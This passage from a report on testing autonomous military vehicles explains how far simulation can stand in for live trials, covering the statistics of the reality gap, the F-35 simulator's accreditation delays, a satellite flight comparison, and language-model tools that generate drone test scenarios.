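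On the track, the truck mostly matches the simulator. But with low sun on a wet road, the simulator predicted detection at 30 metres, and the real camera manages only 20. The simulator had left out glare from the wet surface. Engineers add the glare, rerun the whole batch and find thousands more combinations in which the truck would react too late. The testers take a new sample to the track. Once the results agree, they add the steering, then the brakes and finally a driver, repeating the cycle each time. The F-16 team similarly simulated each dive over smooth ground before flying it.

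The cycle saves most of its work by dropping the 90 per cent of combinations that look easy. This is also its greatest weakness, because if the simulator is wrong about those combinations, none of the track tests will reveal the error. Testers can reduce this risk by picking some track tests at random from the easy group. Ten such tests would have an 89 per cent chance of revealing an error that affects a fifth of the group, but less than a 10 per cent chance if it affects only one combination in 100.

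### Faults that the simulator omits

Suppose that dust on the lens makes the truck miss the obstacle in 0.5 per cent of real encounters, and the simulator does not model dust. A million simulated runs would not reveal the fault, but 299 live trials would have a 78 per cent chance of revealing it (1 − 0.995²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.78). Testers who put a million failure-free simulated runs into the zero-failure formula would conclude that the failure rate is below three in a million, when the true rate is more than 1,600 times as high.

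The same limit applies to any simulator:

true failure rate ≤ failure rate in the simulator + rate at which the simulator passes cases that fail in reality

Extra simulated runs only make the first term on the right more precise. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the second term is below 1 per cent, testers need 299 live trials, each compared with a matching simulated run, without finding a case that passed in the simulator and failed in reality. Live trials are therefore still needed, as part of simulation validation, which means checking the simulator against real measurements to learn where to trust it. Officials can then accredit the simulator, which means deciding that it is good enough for one stated use, so accreditation for braking on dry gravel does not cover detecting people in fog.

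This can still save a lot of live testing, because the truck and the roads stay the same even if the decision software changes every month. If 299 comparisons stayed valid through 50 versions of the software, the programme would avoid about 14,650 live trials. But a new version may drive differently. If it swerves harder than any earlier one, its simulated results depend on modelled tyre behaviour at angles that nobody has compared with reality. Testers therefore need some new live trials after each update, particularly where the new version makes different choices from the old one.

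Retrofits make it harder to close the reality gap, the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and in the world. A simulator needs to reproduce how the vehicle steers, brakes and responds to commands. For 20-year-old trucks, the data needed to model this may be missing or proprietary, and the trucks have worn differently from one another.

Suppose stopping distances average 28 metres both in a simulator and in the real fleet of trucks, but the standard deviation is 0.5 metres in the simulator and 2 metres in the fleet. With a wall 30 metres away, the simulator predicts a collision about once in 32,000 stops, while the real trucks would hit the wall about once in six. The Department of Defense therefore advises testers to compare the spread of results as well as the average.

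Some decision software also behaves less realistically when the simulation speeds up. If the truck's software makes a new plan ten times a second by its own clock, and the simulated world runs 100 times faster than normal, the truck travels 150 metres between plans. Engineers can make the simulator wait for each plan, but only if the software can use the simulator's clock. Otherwise they have to run the simulation at normal speed, and the 16-hour batch takes 68 days, so simulation can't keep up with monthly updates either.

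People are harder to simulate than vehicles. A simulated driver grabs the wheel only in ways a programmer expected, and a simulated enemy doesn't invent new decoys after losing tanks. Real people can take part, but the simulation must then run in real time, and they know their mistakes won't kill anyone.

### Eight years to validate a fighter simulator

The F-35 Joint Simulation Environment is useful evidence of how demanding validation can be. F-35 testers needed to see how the jets would perform against dense, modern air defences that no test range could reproduce. Testers of added autonomous functions have the same reason to want a simulator, although the F-35 is not a retrofit and its pilots make the decisions. The F-35 testers planned 64 trials in the simulator as the last part of the aircraft's initial operational testing.

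In 2015 the programme office moved work on the F-35 simulator from Lockheed Martin to a government team in Maryland and expected it to finish in 2017. The completion date then slipped by nearly a year every year, according to DOT&E's fiscal 2021 report, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*. The team had underestimated how hard it would be to integrate the many models and get the result accredited. In August 2020, the programme office found that the simulator did not fully represent the F-35 and that testers could not use it until engineers fixed it (GAO). Programme head Eric Fick told Congress that the team had to show that the simulator could exactly duplicate data from real flights, according to Defense Daily. An independent review in May 2021 concluded that the work needed more money and people.

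Aviation Week's *U.S. Military Training Nears Leap In Simulation Capability* reports that disputes over intellectual property and software licences added to the delay. Meanwhile, the Pentagon kept buying F-35s, and GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2022) warned that the Pentagon would own a third of the F-35s it planned to buy before deciding whether the aircraft was ready for full-rate production.

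Officials accredited the simulator, with limitations, on 1 September 2023. It still had 65 known deficiencies, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for fiscal 2023. The test office reviewed the workarounds and judged that the trials would be adequate. Testers then finished all 64 trials within the month: 11 of defence against aircraft, 22 of defence against cruise missiles and 31 of combined attack missions. DOT&E records that the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024.

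Eight years of preparation led to less than a month of trials. Accepting 65 deficiencies may have been reasonable, since accreditation covers only one use, but outsiders can't tell from the number alone how far the results could be wrong. The simulator provided an enemy that testers could not assemble on a range, but it did not provide many trials. Even 64 trials without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 4.6 per cent.

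The simulator didn't keep pace with the F-35's software either. In fiscal 2021, test pilots flew 12 versions of the software, about one a month. When the simulator was finally ready for the original tests, it needed new models of the aircraft, weapons and threats before testers could use it for the newer software. The programme had hoped to replace some test flights with work in Lockheed Martin's laboratories. DOT&E found that this plan had failed because the laboratories couldn't reproduce realistic flight conditions or enough targets. It also reported that updates had often made other functions worse, and that developmental test teams lacked the money for thorough regression testing.

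A simulator for a single added function should be much cheaper. For the army truck, it would need to model a road, some obstacles and a driver, but not an enemy air defence network. However, the F-35 team had advantages that most retrofit programmes lack, including a digital model from the aircraft's maker and a large amount of recent flight data.

### A satellite that matched its simulations

Few test teams publish how closely their simulations matched reality, and the X-62A team did not. Hobbs and colleagues give a fuller account, though for a small satellite. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning had to keep a sensor pointed in an assigned direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. The team ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests on the satellite's processor and eight that included its control hardware, and then tested the network in orbit.

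Ten realistic tests on the processor revealed two problems that the simple simulations had missed. The software had an error in how it calculated its pointing commands, and it issued them too often for the satellite to settle in between.

The satellite's behaviour in orbit closely matched the ground tests. Its orientation usually stayed within 5 degrees of the predictions, and the largest differences occurred while it settled after big turns. About 1,250 seconds into one run, the satellite broke one of its two requirements by turning more than 30 degrees away from its assigned direction to avoid the Sun. A monitor trained only on simulated data had begun predicting this breach at about 900 seconds.

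However, the team ran the simulations in this comparison after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting conditions. Hobbs and colleagues explain that nobody can know those conditions precisely enough in advance, so ground tests predict trends and limits more than exact paths. The comparison shows that the simulator could reproduce a completed flight, which is easier than predicting a future one.

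A satellite is also much easier to simulate than a truck, because there is no dust, traffic or drivers' reactions to model, and the network didn't have to interpret images. The result is good evidence that simulation can reproduce how a machine moves when the physics is well understood, but it says almost nothing about simulating camera images, where a truck simulator is most likely to be wrong.

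### Test scenarios written by AI

Someone also has to think of the situations to simulate. *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (Duvvuru, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone that was following a person on an electric scooter when a dog ran across. The drone started tracking the dog and crashed into a tree. A designed experiment would have included that case only if a tester had thought to include dogs among the things the drone might encounter.

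AutoSimTest, a system developed by Duvvuru and colleagues, uses language models to suggest test scenarios. A developer describes what to test, and one AI agent drafts a scenario using 205 records of drone incidents from British accident investigators, NASA and Wikipedia. After a person checks the draft, two more agents turn it into a mission and simulator settings. Automatic rules reject invalid values, and a fourth agent analyses the flight logs. The researchers tried the system with two common drone flight controllers and report that it produced more varied tests with less manual work.

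Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang (2026) describe a newer design in *AutonomyLens* that would use each failure to write the next test. For example, if a drone loses track of a missing person near dense trees when gusts and poor satellite reception occur together, the software would propose stronger gusts, a different path for the person or an earlier loss of signal. They have not published measured results, but their interviews with developers suggested that automating the set-up and analysis could cut the effort by an estimated 50 to 80 per cent. They also warn that language models can invent convincing explanations for a failure, so developers need to check each explanation against the recorded data.

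These tools will probably improve quickly, and they help make up for the limits of a tester's imagination, but they don't make the simulator more accurate. The dog scenario is useful only if the simulated dog looks enough like a real dog to confuse the tracker. Records of civilian accidents contain little about jamming, decoys or camouflage, so a military version would need combat records. On small attack drones, those records are often lost with the drone.

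### How far testers can rely on simulation

The Department of Defense's guidebook describes simulation as "offering a solution to address all operational conditions and edge cases", but warns in the same part that it "should not be viewed as a replacement" for live testing. Both statements can be true if "all" means all the conditions engineers have put into the simulator. A programme manager short of money could easily act on the first statement and forget the second, and the Department lists overreliance on simulation as a risk.

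The case that simulation can keep pace is strong where the main problem is the number of tests or their danger. No army could check every monthly update adequately with live trials alone. Sofia and colleagues want every update to go through simulation, then tests with real hardware, then live trials before it reaches a unit. But they also say that testers need ways to determine which simulated failures are likely to occur in reality. The F-35 programme was well funded and had plenty of flight data, yet it could not keep its simulator up to date with its aircraft, which supports the sceptics.

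On this evidence, simulation can keep pace when a function depends mainly on physics that engineers have measured, as with ground collision avoidance or braking in a convoy. Testers can then use a few live trials to check a very large number of simulated ones. Simulation can't yet keep pace when a function has to recognise objects or when people react to it, because testers then need many new comparisons with live trials, and faster computers won't make those trials quicker to run.

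Testers can collect those comparisons faster for retrofits because the vehicles are already in service. An army could fit the camera and computer to 60 trucks, leave the steering motor disconnected, and record what the software would have done while soldiers drive as usual. If each truck met five relevant obstacles a week, the fleet would record 300 cases a week, so testers would have the 299 they need in about a week. The recordings would show whether the camera detected each obstacle and how the software responded, but testers would still need a track to find out what happens after the truck swerves.

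A programme can also reduce the amount of testing it needs. The Department of Defense accepts weaker evidence about complex software if the vehicle carries a validated run-time monitor that can override the software. Approving a function for a narrower range of conditions also helps. If an army approves the evasive turn only for daylight, dry roads and moderate speeds, and this cuts 12 conditions from five levels each to three, the number of combinations falls from 244,140,625 to 531,441. Testers then also have to check that drivers know when to switch the function off.
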